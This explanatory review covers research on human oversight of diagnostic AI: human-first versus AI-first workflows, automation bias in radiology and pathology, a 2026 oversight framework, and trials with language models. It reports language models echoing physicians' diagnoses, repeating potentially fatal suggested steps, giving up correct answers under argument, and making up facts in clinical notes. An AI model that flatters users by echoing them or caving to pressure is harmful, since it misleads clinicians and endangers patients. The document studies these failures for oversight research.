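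Shared errors weaken the human-first design further. Suppose the person is wrong in 50 of the 100 cases the AI gets wrong, instead of 25, with both overall error rates unchanged. The final error rate rises to 14%, the catch rate falls to 40%, and the person would need to accept about 86% of correct challenges to match the original AI-first result. The AI-first reviewer would probably catch fewer errors too, because she would have the same blind spots when reading the AI's draft.

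AI echoing does more damage. If the AI sees the person's answer and repeats it in a third of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed, the final error rate is 17%. If the AI's agreement with a wrong answer counts as an AI error, the catch rate drops to about 27%, below the AI-first design's 30%. Even if the person accepted every remaining correct challenge, the final error rate would fall only to 11%.

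| Design | Final error | AI-error catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 10% | 0% |
| AI-first | 8.8% | 30% |
| Human-first | 13% | 60% |
| Human-first, 79% of correct challenges accepted | 8.7% | 60% |
| Human-first, more shared errors | 14% | 40% |
| Human-first, a third of disagreements echoed away | 17% | 27% |

A clinic can avoid this kind of echoing by having the AI record its reading before it receives the doctor's. The doctor does not need to see the AI's reading until she has entered her diagnosis.

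The example assumes that, working alone, the person would correctly judge 75 of the 100 cases the AI gets wrong, but only 30 after seeing the AI's answer. This difference represents anchoring and automation bias, and experiments on the order of work need to measure it. If it were much smaller, AI-first would do well on both measures. The example also ignores the time each design takes. Human-first requires a full human judgment in all 1,000 cases, so a fair comparison would let the AI-first reviewers spend the hours they save on something useful.

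### Blame without power

Critics of human oversight argue that it can protect an AI's makers more than the people its errors affect. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in such a system a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. As Chiodo and colleagues summarize her argument, this can allow a faulty AI to stay in use. Ben Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms generally fail to fix the algorithms' basic flaws, while making them look legitimate and shielding vendors and agencies from accountability.

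Chiodo and colleagues use a fatal crash in March 2018 as an example. An Uber test car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The car first detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, then spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time. Criminal and civil liability fell on the employee, and Uber was absolved.

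The warning was useless, but the case only partly fits the pattern of blame without power. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, for about six seconds, and someone watching the road might have braked in time. Nineteen minutes is also less than the half hour for which Bainbridge thought a person could watch effectively. Still, Uber had created a job in which a person had nothing to do for long periods and then had to act at once, and investigators also criticized the company's safety culture. It is hard to see why the employee alone should have been liable.

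In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) extend the argument to AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Their report for the research institute Data & Society draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They warn that users can become "liability sponges" for failures that others helped to cause. A pause button is little use to a user who cannot tell when to press it. To intervene in time, users need adequate knowledge of the system, a sufficient view of what it is doing, and meaningful control over it.

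One reply is to keep the reviews but give reviewers more power. Passi and Singh take roughly this position. They want the companies that build agents to make the agents' work easier to inspect and steer, and the organizations that deploy them to give overseers time, training and authority. Another reply is that even a very limited power can matter, as when a person can only refuse to launch a missile. Chiodo and colleagues call a setup "trivial monitoring" if the person can only stop the machine, but they acknowledge other scholars' argument that such a gatekeeper may have a crucial safety role.

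A human-centered design gives the person more influence, but it doesn't remove the problem of blame. Chiodo and colleagues argue that repeated exchanges between person and machine give the person more agency but make it harder to tell who is responsible for the result. A log of objections can also expose the doctor to blame. In the numerical example, 90 of 1,000 patients would have a wrong final diagnosis and a logged AI objection that was correct. A doctor who expects a lawyer to read that log may start accepting objections to protect herself, including wrong ones, which would leave her little real freedom to keep her first judgment.

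### The 2026 oversight framework

Most of these arguments concern one person and one AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) takes a wider view. It was written after a 2025 seminar in Germany by twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Overseers monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe, so this test, unlike the two measures in the numerical example, accounts for the seriousness of errors.

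The framework separates the task layer from the oversight layer. In one example, the task layer includes an AI that marks possible bleeding on a head scan and a radiologist who makes the diagnosis. A senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for declining AI performance belong to the oversight layer. The same person can have a role in both, as when the diagnosing radiologist overrides a wrong output and reports a pattern of similar errors.

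Oversight has at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs, systemic oversight with the design and performance of the whole system, and compliance oversight with legal and contractual duties. This division partly answers the objection that overseers are blamed for problems they have no power to fix. A radiologist may be unable to repair or withdraw the AI, but she can report the problem to someone who can.

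Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention works only if overseers are able to act and have a feasible action to take. These conditions build on the account by Sterz and colleagues and apply to both designs. The definition itself is closer to a machine-centered one because it starts with an AI system and its risks.

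Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In a handover, a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and AI together perform better than either alone. In the numerical example, the human-first design is better at error detection, with a 60% catch rate. Only the AI-first design achieves synergy, and it does so narrowly, with 8.8% final errors compared with 10% for the AI alone.

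Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. Finding this before a system goes into use is helpful, but the exercise tested only whether the template was practical, not whether organizations that use it prevent more harm. They also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting AI agents, which might need guardrails before deployment.

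## Experiments on showing the AI's answer before or after the human's own

The numerical example assumed that people judge far fewer cases correctly after seeing a wrong answer from an AI. Researchers have looked for this effect in online workers, radiologists and pathologists. Only a few studies varied whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's answer. Most showed everyone the AI's answer and measured how much a wrong one misled them. Those studies are evidence about the risks of showing the AI's answer first, but not about whether having people answer first removes those risks.

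### Lay participants

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked online workers to predict whether defendants released before trial would miss court or be rearrested, and how risky loan applicants were. They showed the workers a statistical model's risk estimate in several ways. Almost every version made the workers' predictions more accurate. But the workers could not judge their own accuracy or the model's in any version, and they did not adjust their reliance on the model to how well it performed. They also responded to the model in racially biased ways.

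In one version of the experiment, people recorded their own prediction before seeing the model's. According to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people who predicted first made better decisions. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes the gain as marginal and cites a similar experiment that detected no difference in performance between people who predicted before seeing the model's prediction and those who predicted after.

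Buçinca and colleagues ran an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace each meal's highest-carbohydrate ingredient with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI recommended swaps and explained them, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the recommendation at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They either answered before seeing the recommendation and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

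| Share of correct choices | No AI | Recommendation shown at once | Think-first designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Best complete swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best complete swap, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people in the think-first designs removed the right ingredient more than three times as often as people who saw the recommendation immediately, but they still did much worse than people with no AI. Over all the meals, the two groups with an AI did about equally well, so the think-first group must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that it removed the right ingredient in about 67% of those meals, against about 72% for the other group.

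The three think-first designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of answering first. A 30-second delay may work as well as having people record their own answer before seeing the AI's.

Participants rated the think-first designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but not as more difficult. People handled wrong advice best in the conditions where they liked and trusted the system least. Among people who said in a short questionnaire that they enjoy mental effort, the think-first designs raised the share who found the best swap when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. It was also the group who enjoy mental effort that liked the think-first designs less than the simpler interface.

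### Veterinary radiologists

Laypeople choosing ingredients have little expertise that an AI could distort. Fogliato and colleagues instead tested professionals on a task close to their daily work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, each read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each. An AI gave each finding a confidence score and flagged any that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the image. The other eight recorded their answers first, then saw the output and could revise.

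| | AI shown with the image | Radiologist answered first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only for findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

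Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it slightly less often, whether it was right or wrong. The study had only 19 participants, so the differences in the last three rows could be partly due to chance.

The AI's influence is easier to see near the 60% threshold. Radiologists who had the AI's output from the start reported 48% of the findings that scored just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it, a jump of 28 points. In the answer-first group the jump was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. That group hardly ever revised its answers, so its jump mostly reflects differences in the X-rays, and the 13-point gap between the groups is a rough estimate of what the flag added. Flags had little influence on findings that would need immediate care. Radiologists who had the AI's output from the start reported 67% of these when flagged, compared with 65% in the answer-first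 group. For other flagged findings, the shares were 76% and 65%.

The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, mostly where they disagreed with the AI. They changed their answers in about one in twenty of these disagreements, which was probably too few. The AI was 94% accurate, and the accuracy figures imply it was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements. Even if every revision was an improvement, the radiologists accepted fewer than one in ten of the AI's correct challenges. In the earlier numerical example, people in a human-first design needed to accept 79% of correct challenges to match the AI-first design. In the radiologists' defense, the standard for "correct" was a majority vote of 10 to 13 colleagues, who often disagreed among themselves.

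Accuracy is also a poor measure here. Only 7% of the findings were present, so a person who answered "absent" every time would have scored 93%, higher than either group of radiologists. The two groups missed nearly the same share of the findings that were present, 16% and 17%.

Both groups averaged a little over three minutes an image, whether they answered before or after seeing the AI's answer. But individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The answer-first group nevertheless gave the AI a lower rating for helping them work faster, 2.5 out of 7 against 4.2 in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes extra mental effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption.

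Seeing the AI's output from the start made radiologists more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, an effect that a hospital might want. They wanted one 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who gave their own answer first. These percentages are based on small numbers, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

### Wrong suggestions and experience

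*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with an AI-first system that was wrong much more often than its users expected. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

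| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives the AI-error catch rate, which was below half even for the most experienced group. But the study had no group reading without AI suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 mammograms that the AI got wrong may have been hard to rate even without a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. The experiment is good evidence that AI can mislead experts, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

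Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, included the missing comparison with unaided reading. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. They read every scan once with a commercial AI and once without it, at least four weeks apart. When using the AI, they had to look at its marks before the original images. The AI gave at least one false alarm on ten of the scans.

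The AI's false alarms easily misled the three least experienced readers. They rated the falsely flagged places certainly normal 63% of the time without the AI and 23% of the time with it, and the number of follow-up MRI scans they recommended for these places rose from 9 to 21. For the three moderately experienced readers, certainly-normal ratings fell from 60% to 47%, which could be due to chance. The three most experienced readers gave that rating 63% of the time in both conditions. Even without the AI, all three groups had some doubt about more than a third of these places, which supports the suspicion that difficult images caused part of the drop in the mammography experiment.

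The same inexperienced readers also gained the most, with the AI raising the share of aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%. Average reading time across the nine radiologists fell from 179 to 136 seconds. A hospital worried about missed aneurysms might accept the extra MRI scans, though perhaps not as many as routine use would produce. Kim and colleagues estimate from published accuracy figures for such systems that only one in nine positive AI results would be correct if 2% of patients had an aneurysm.

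Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a positive AI result for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Recording their own answer before seeing the AI's would not remove that pressure, because the AI's result would still be on record.

All the AI errors Kim and colleagues studied were false alarms, and many of their readers weren't much concerned about aneurysms the AI might miss. An eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews suggests that AI misses are a reason for concern. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but this is the clearest sign of errors of omission in these experiments.

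In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates on screen, and on average their estimates moved closer to the truth. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level needed for one kind of DNA test. Experts switched to the AI's side of this threshold in 67 of 560 assisted estimates. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

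Advice can therefore improve the average estimate and still change more decisions near a cutoff from right to wrong than from wrong to right. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and a pathologist who estimates 24% one week may well estimate 27% two weeks later without seeing any advice. Some of the 67 switches, in both directions, probably reflect this ordinary variation.

The experts had only ten seconds for half of the images. Wrong advice overturned right answers in about 7% of all assisted estimates with or without the time limit, but the resulting errors were larger with it, averaging 28 percentage points from the truth compared with 19. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so confidence in an assisted answer isn't a good sign that the person has checked it.

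### A second reader after an AI or a radiologist

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) kept the order of work the same and varied who made the first reading. Four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They could see the boxes the first reader had drawn around suspicious areas, and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. The first reader was a commercial AI in a randomly chosen half of the cases and one of five radiologists in the other half. A separate random choice determined whether the second reader knew which it was.

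Everyone in this experiment saw another reader's answer before giving their own, so no one judged a case unaided. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the first answer's source.

| | Cancers detected | Healthy breasts correctly cleared | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Final decision after the AI | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Radiologist first readers alone | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
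| Final decision after a radiologist | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the second row as the AI's own performance, which makes the AI look better than it was. Second readers added nearly seven points to the AI's accuracy and half a point to the radiologists'. These gains are approximate, since the paper's table of paired outcomes implies a lower accuracy for the first readings overall. The final decisions were still worse after the AI than after a radiologist because the AI had given so many more false alarms. After the AI, second readers mostly removed false alarms, while after a radiologist they mostly found additional cancers. Removing the AI's false alarms may have left them less attention for unmarked cancers.

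After adjusting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI rather than a radiologist. Sossavi and colleagues take this as a sign that radiologists scrutinize an AI more closely than a colleague. The AI's errors might instead have been easier to spot, since the statistical model doesn't account for how obvious an error was. Many of the AI's false alarms were boxes around harmless calcium deposits. Second readers rejected 63% of the false alarms on large deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

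Second readers corrected an error in 13.6% of readings when they did not know who had read first, and in 19.1% when they did. These percentages seem to include readings with no error to correct, because the outcome table shows that second readers corrected 213 of 446 first-reading errors, almost half. Telling second readers who read first takes almost no effort, so even a modest gain would justify it.

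The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a radiologist had marked. In six of the 13 cases they did not know that the marks came from an AI, so prejudice against machines cannot fully explain the dismissals. A reader who has just dismissed several boxes around calcium deposits may pay less attention to the next box, whether it came from an AI or a radiologist.

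These figures don't predict results in routine screening, where two radiologists often read independently, earlier mammograms are usually available and cancer is much rarer.

### Why resisting wrong advice and ignoring right advice go together

A person who receives an AI's answer usually cannot tell directly whether it is right. If answering first simply leads them to give the AI less weight, they will reject more of its wrong answers and more of its right ones. Rosbach and colleagues use a simple model of this, in which a final estimate is a weighted average:

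final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI's estimate.

In their data, the experts gave the AI's estimate a weight, *w*, of about 0.44, almost as much as they gave their own earlier estimates. Suppose a pathologist thinks 20% of the cells are tumor cells and the AI's estimate is 40%. With this weight she ends up at about 29%, above the 25% cutoff. The same weighting spoils a correct decision if the true figure is 22% and corrects a wrong one if it is 35%. A design that reduced *w* to below 0.25 would keep her under the cutoff, preventing both the error and the correction.

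People may also adopt an AI's general tendency to raise or withhold alarms. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) distinguishes this from overreliance, in which wrong suggestions increase mistakes of every kind. Three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without an AI and six weeks later with one. The AI tended to withhold alarms, and it made the radiologists more likely to do so too. The share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%, while the share of cancers they detected fell from 81% to 75%. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had previously missed.

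Final accuracy in that study rose from 74% to 80%, although the radiologists found 23 fewer cancers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many fewer false alarms would justify each missed cancer. In a real screening population, where almost everyone is healthy, the fall in false alarms would affect far more women, but each missed cancer would be just as serious.

The veterinary results give a rough idea of when answering first would be worthwhile for accuracy alone. Radiologists who answered first were four points more accurate when the AI was wrong and two points less accurate when it was right. If those differences held elsewhere, answering first would raise final accuracy only with an AI that was wrong more than a third of the time, which few hospitals would buy. With an AI that was right 94% of the time, it would lower final accuracy by about 1.6 points. Both differences are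 uncertain, so the threshold is too.

To reject only the wrong advice, people need some other way to tell it from right advice. Experience seems to help, as it did for the aneurysm readers, and information that the AI lacks might help too. These experiments mostly withheld such information. The veterinary radiologists had one image per dog and no medical history, and the mammogram readers in both the Swedish study and the second-reader experiment had no earlier images. Image-reading experiments may therefore underestimate how well clinicians who have met the patient, as the doctor in the COPD case had, can tell an AI's good objections from its bad ones.

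## Randomized experiments with language models in diagnosis

In the image-reading experiments, the AI mostly supplied a mark, a score or a percentage. A large language model can write a list of possible diagnoses, give the evidence for and against each, and discuss them with the doctor. It can also read the doctor's answer before giving its own, so in human-first designs the doctor's answer can anchor the AI's.

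### AI as a first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians do better when a language model answers before they do or after. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The cases came from real patients and included the history, examination and test results. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group had written them.

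The AI was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. Twenty-seven physicians used it as a first opinion, reading its analysis before they wrote their own answers. The other 43 used it as a second opinion. They answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised what they had written. In both groups, the system could also compare its analysis with the physician's and criticize each diagnosis, so both workflows partly followed a critique design and differed mainly in order.

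| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% or 90% |

The 75% is the score of the second-opinion group's first answers, since the trial had no separate control group. These physicians looked at every case twice, and some might have improved their answers the second time without an AI. The AI's score alone is 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The higher figure is probably a median, because the discussion gives a median of 89.5%, while the other scores in the table are means. Both figures come from only 30 AI answers.

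The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 8 points. The trial was large enough to detect a 10-point difference but could easily have missed a smaller one.

On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the first-opinion group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points. These decisions matter most to a patient, but they account for only 4 of the 19 points, so the difference is about a third of a point per case. It was also a secondary result, and the statistical test seems to have treated cases as independent even though each physician contributed several. The result is fairly weak evidence that AI-first is better, and it does not support a human-first design.

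After the second-opinion physicians read the AI's response, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, for a total gain of 102 points, and fell in 12, for a total loss of 13. The veterinary radiologists who answered first changed their minds in only about one in twenty disagreements with the AI. A physician who has forgotten a disease can often see that it fits once someone mentions it, but a shadow on an X-ray looks much the same after the AI has flagged it.

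Cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with the AI second, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians in the AI-second group who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

The trial does not show how often participants caught the AI's errors, because the results do not separate the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong.

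### AI echoing

The AI had custom instructions to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues noticed that it often seemed not to, so they examined 29 of its analyses from each group. In 48% of the second-opinion cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses. In the first-opinion cases, where the AI had not seen any physician's answers, its list contained all three of a second-opinion physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

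This is AI echoing. The difference, 14 of 29 against 1 of 29, is too large to dismiss, even though the sample covered only two of the six cases and another language model judged which diagnoses matched.

A language model generates its answer from all the text it has received, including the physician's diagnoses, even if it is told to ignore them. Developers also train these models partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The AI in this trial listed five diagnoses, so when it repeated the physician's three, it had room for only two new ones.

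Echoing also makes the trial harder to interpret. The second-opinion physicians worked in a different order, but they also received advice from a less independent AI. The first-opinion group's advantage on final diagnoses and next steps may have come from better advice, in which case it says little about whether physicians should answer first. (A few of the physicians who broke the rules had pasted in only the case, and so got an independent reading by accident.)

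Physicians are unlikely to notice the problem. In the second-opinion group, 97% said seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses, but some of that confidence must have come from reading their own ideas repeated by the AI.

### Good and bad input across 21 model variants

In a follow-up study, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested the models in 21 variants, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. No physicians took part. The researchers simulated the clinician's input and ran each case 20 times under each condition.

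In one condition, the model received only the case. In a second, it also received an expert's input, which listed possible diagnoses, including the correct one, and appropriate next steps. In the third, the input was misleading, omitting the correct diagnosis and proposing steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly take, some of them dangerous.

Expert input raised the share of AI lists that contained the correct diagnosis for all 21 variants, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Misleading input lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was significant for 14 variants. The share fell most for GPT-4o, by 29.8 points, and barely changed for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Everett and colleagues used a model of GPT-4o's generation, so echoing may have been worse in their trial than it would be with a newer model.

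The gain from expert input is less useful than it looks because the expert's list already contained the correct diagnosis. A model could improve by copying it, and a clinician learns nothing from getting her own correct diagnosis back. A second reader is most valuable when the clinician has missed the diagnosis, which is the case the misleading input represents.

An average loss of 5.4 points is fairly small, but the models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Expert raters had judged that some of the misleading next steps could lead to a patient's death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps in at least one of its 20 runs, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11%.

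Lopez and colleagues tested several remedies:

- **Running the case many times.** Keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the 20 runs cut the average share of potentially fatal suggestions repeated from 32% to 5%. It also kept 73% of the expert's helpful steps. Twenty runs cost more than one, of course.
- **Telling the model that the clinician is unsure.** The researchers added a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the input, told the model that the user was inexperienced, or did both. In the three models tested, this recovered the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input and kept the gains from expert input. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.
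- **More reasoning.** GPT-5 lost 10.4 points to misleading input without reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, showed a similar improvement, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not.

A clinic could apply the second remedy by automatically adding the statement of uncertainty to every request, because it did no harm when the input was good. The remedy would then not depend on clinicians knowing when they are wrong, so it would also cover a confidently mistaken doctor, who won't say that she is unsure.

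### Recording the AI's answer first

For models that are easily swayed, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's list of diagnoses before entering the clinician's reasoning. The doctor can still answer before seeing the AI's list, because the software can store it and hide it until she has entered her own. Neither the doctor nor the AI then has to be told to ignore the other's answer. The AI should answer before it sees the doctor's answer, even in workflows where the doctor sees the AI's answer first.

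Storing a model's answer does not prevent the model from being swayed in the discussion that follows. Lopez and colleagues also argued with the models after the models had chosen a diagnosis. Plausible arguments for a wrong diagnosis changed GPT-4o's correct answers 97% of the time, and arguments for the correct diagnosis changed its wrong answers every time. The GPT-5 variants with reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis only 6 to 7% of the time, but they also accepted a valid correction only 26 to 28% of the time.

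For an AI used as a second reader, sticking to a wrong answer is probably a lesser fault than agreeing too readily with the doctor, since the doctor makes the decision and can ignore the AI. If the AI changes its answer, the software should keep the original on the screen so that the doctor can see that the AI agreed only after she argued with it.

Patient records contain earlier doctors' diagnoses and often the reasons for ordering a test, so an AI that has not seen the current diagnosis can still repeat an earlier one. In the invented case of the breathless patient, COPD was already in the record, which may be partly why the AI diagnosed it.

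### Serial and concurrent use

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of ordering the work on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. The AI, PULSE, is a medical language model that searches the research literature. Its first-choice diagnosis was correct in 57% of cases, compared with 66% for a senior specialist, 35% for junior specialists and 23% for residents.

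In serial use, five junior specialists made their own diagnoses and then revised them after reading PULSE's output. In concurrent use, three other junior specialists and three residents saw the output with the case from the start. The paper gives the range of results within each group. The last two rows below are calculated from its counts of who was right in which cases.

| | Serial (human-first) | Concurrent (AI-first) |
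| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct final diagnosis | 48–56% | 45–62% |
| AI errors caught | 0–9% | 9–40% |
| AI's correct answers lost | 9–21% | 13–43% |

Contrary to what the theory predicts, the physicians who diagnosed each case before seeing the AI's advice followed the AI more closely than the others and caught almost none of its errors. Huang and colleagues suggest that the advice strongly sways physicians when it comes after their own diagnosis, while physicians who have it from the start treat it as one more source of information. Junior doctors may also take a request to diagnose a case again as a sign that their first answer was wrong.

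But these were different people, only eleven in all, and their individual results varied widely. The diseases were also so rare that junior specialists may have had little basis for disputing the AI. The comparison shows that people who have recorded their own answer won't necessarily defend it, but it is too small to show that a human-first design lowers the catch rate.

### Planted errors

To measure how much wrong advice misleads physicians, researchers need to control when the AI is wrong. Qazi and colleagues did this in a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians had all taken AI training and could choose whether to use the model. One group received correct advice on all six cases, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three.

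The group with flawed advice scored about 73%, and the other group scored about 85%. Since the advice was wrong in only half of the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average difference, or roughly 24 percentage points.

Part of that loss is the missing benefit of correct advice, which the comparison group received, rather than harm from bad advice. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects. Every physician in the trial had also received the training, so it may have reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

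In a 2023 randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect (summarized in Bokov, Panin and colleagues, *AI Consilium*, 2026).

### Google's study of physician oversight

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tested a workflow in which Google's AI, g-AMIE, interviews the patient and a physician approves the result. Despite the title, the design is mostly machine-centered. g-AMIE conducts the interview by text and must not give individual medical advice. It then drafts a clinical note, with diagnoses and a plan, and a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads the draft and the transcript, makes any edits she wants, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

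Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Two comparison groups, one of early-career physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, did the AI's job under the same restrictions. The overseeing physicians did not know who or what had conducted each interview.

| Who conducted the interview | First diagnosis correct | Scenarios in which the overseer's edits improved the diagnoses |
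| --- | --- | --- |
| g-AMIE | 82% | 4 of 60 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63% | 10 of 60 |
| Early-career physicians | 53% | 12 of 60 |

Edits to the AI's drafts made the diagnoses worse in 13 scenarios and better in fewer than a third as many. The overseers used the same interface for all three groups, so the interface alone cannot explain why their edits helped the AI's drafts less. A better draft has fewer errors to correct and more correct content that edits can make worse.

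The edits had other purposes, however. Overseers often shortened the AI's long notes, sometimes by deleting its justification for the diagnoses, and some wrote with billing or later care in mind. The independent physicians who rated the results may not have shared those priorities. Overseers also consistently corrected facts the AI had made up and often added urgent tests or referrals. Much of that benefit would not show up in a rating of the diagnoses.

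The overseers also could not question the patient themselves. They could read what the patient had said, but in interviews they said they wanted more direct contact. In the COPD example, an overseer in this position would learn about the three pillows only if the AI had asked about sleep.

Reviewing the AI's work took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. But overseers found reviewing demanding, and the AI's notes, which were longer than those written by humans, took more time to review. The study had no group in which the physician made a diagnosis before seeing the draft, so it cannot show whether doing so would have made the review more useful.

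### Does the physician lower the AI's accuracy?

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla and two co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that physicians who supervise an AI that outperforms them are likely to make its results worse. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, covers taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical workflows by 2030. They make an exception for radiology, where they think AI and physicians still work best together.

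The best-known evidence for this view is a trial by Goh and colleagues, published in 2024. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on written cases. Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. The trial took place in late 2023, when the physicians had little experience with such tools, and those given GPT-4 could use it however they liked.

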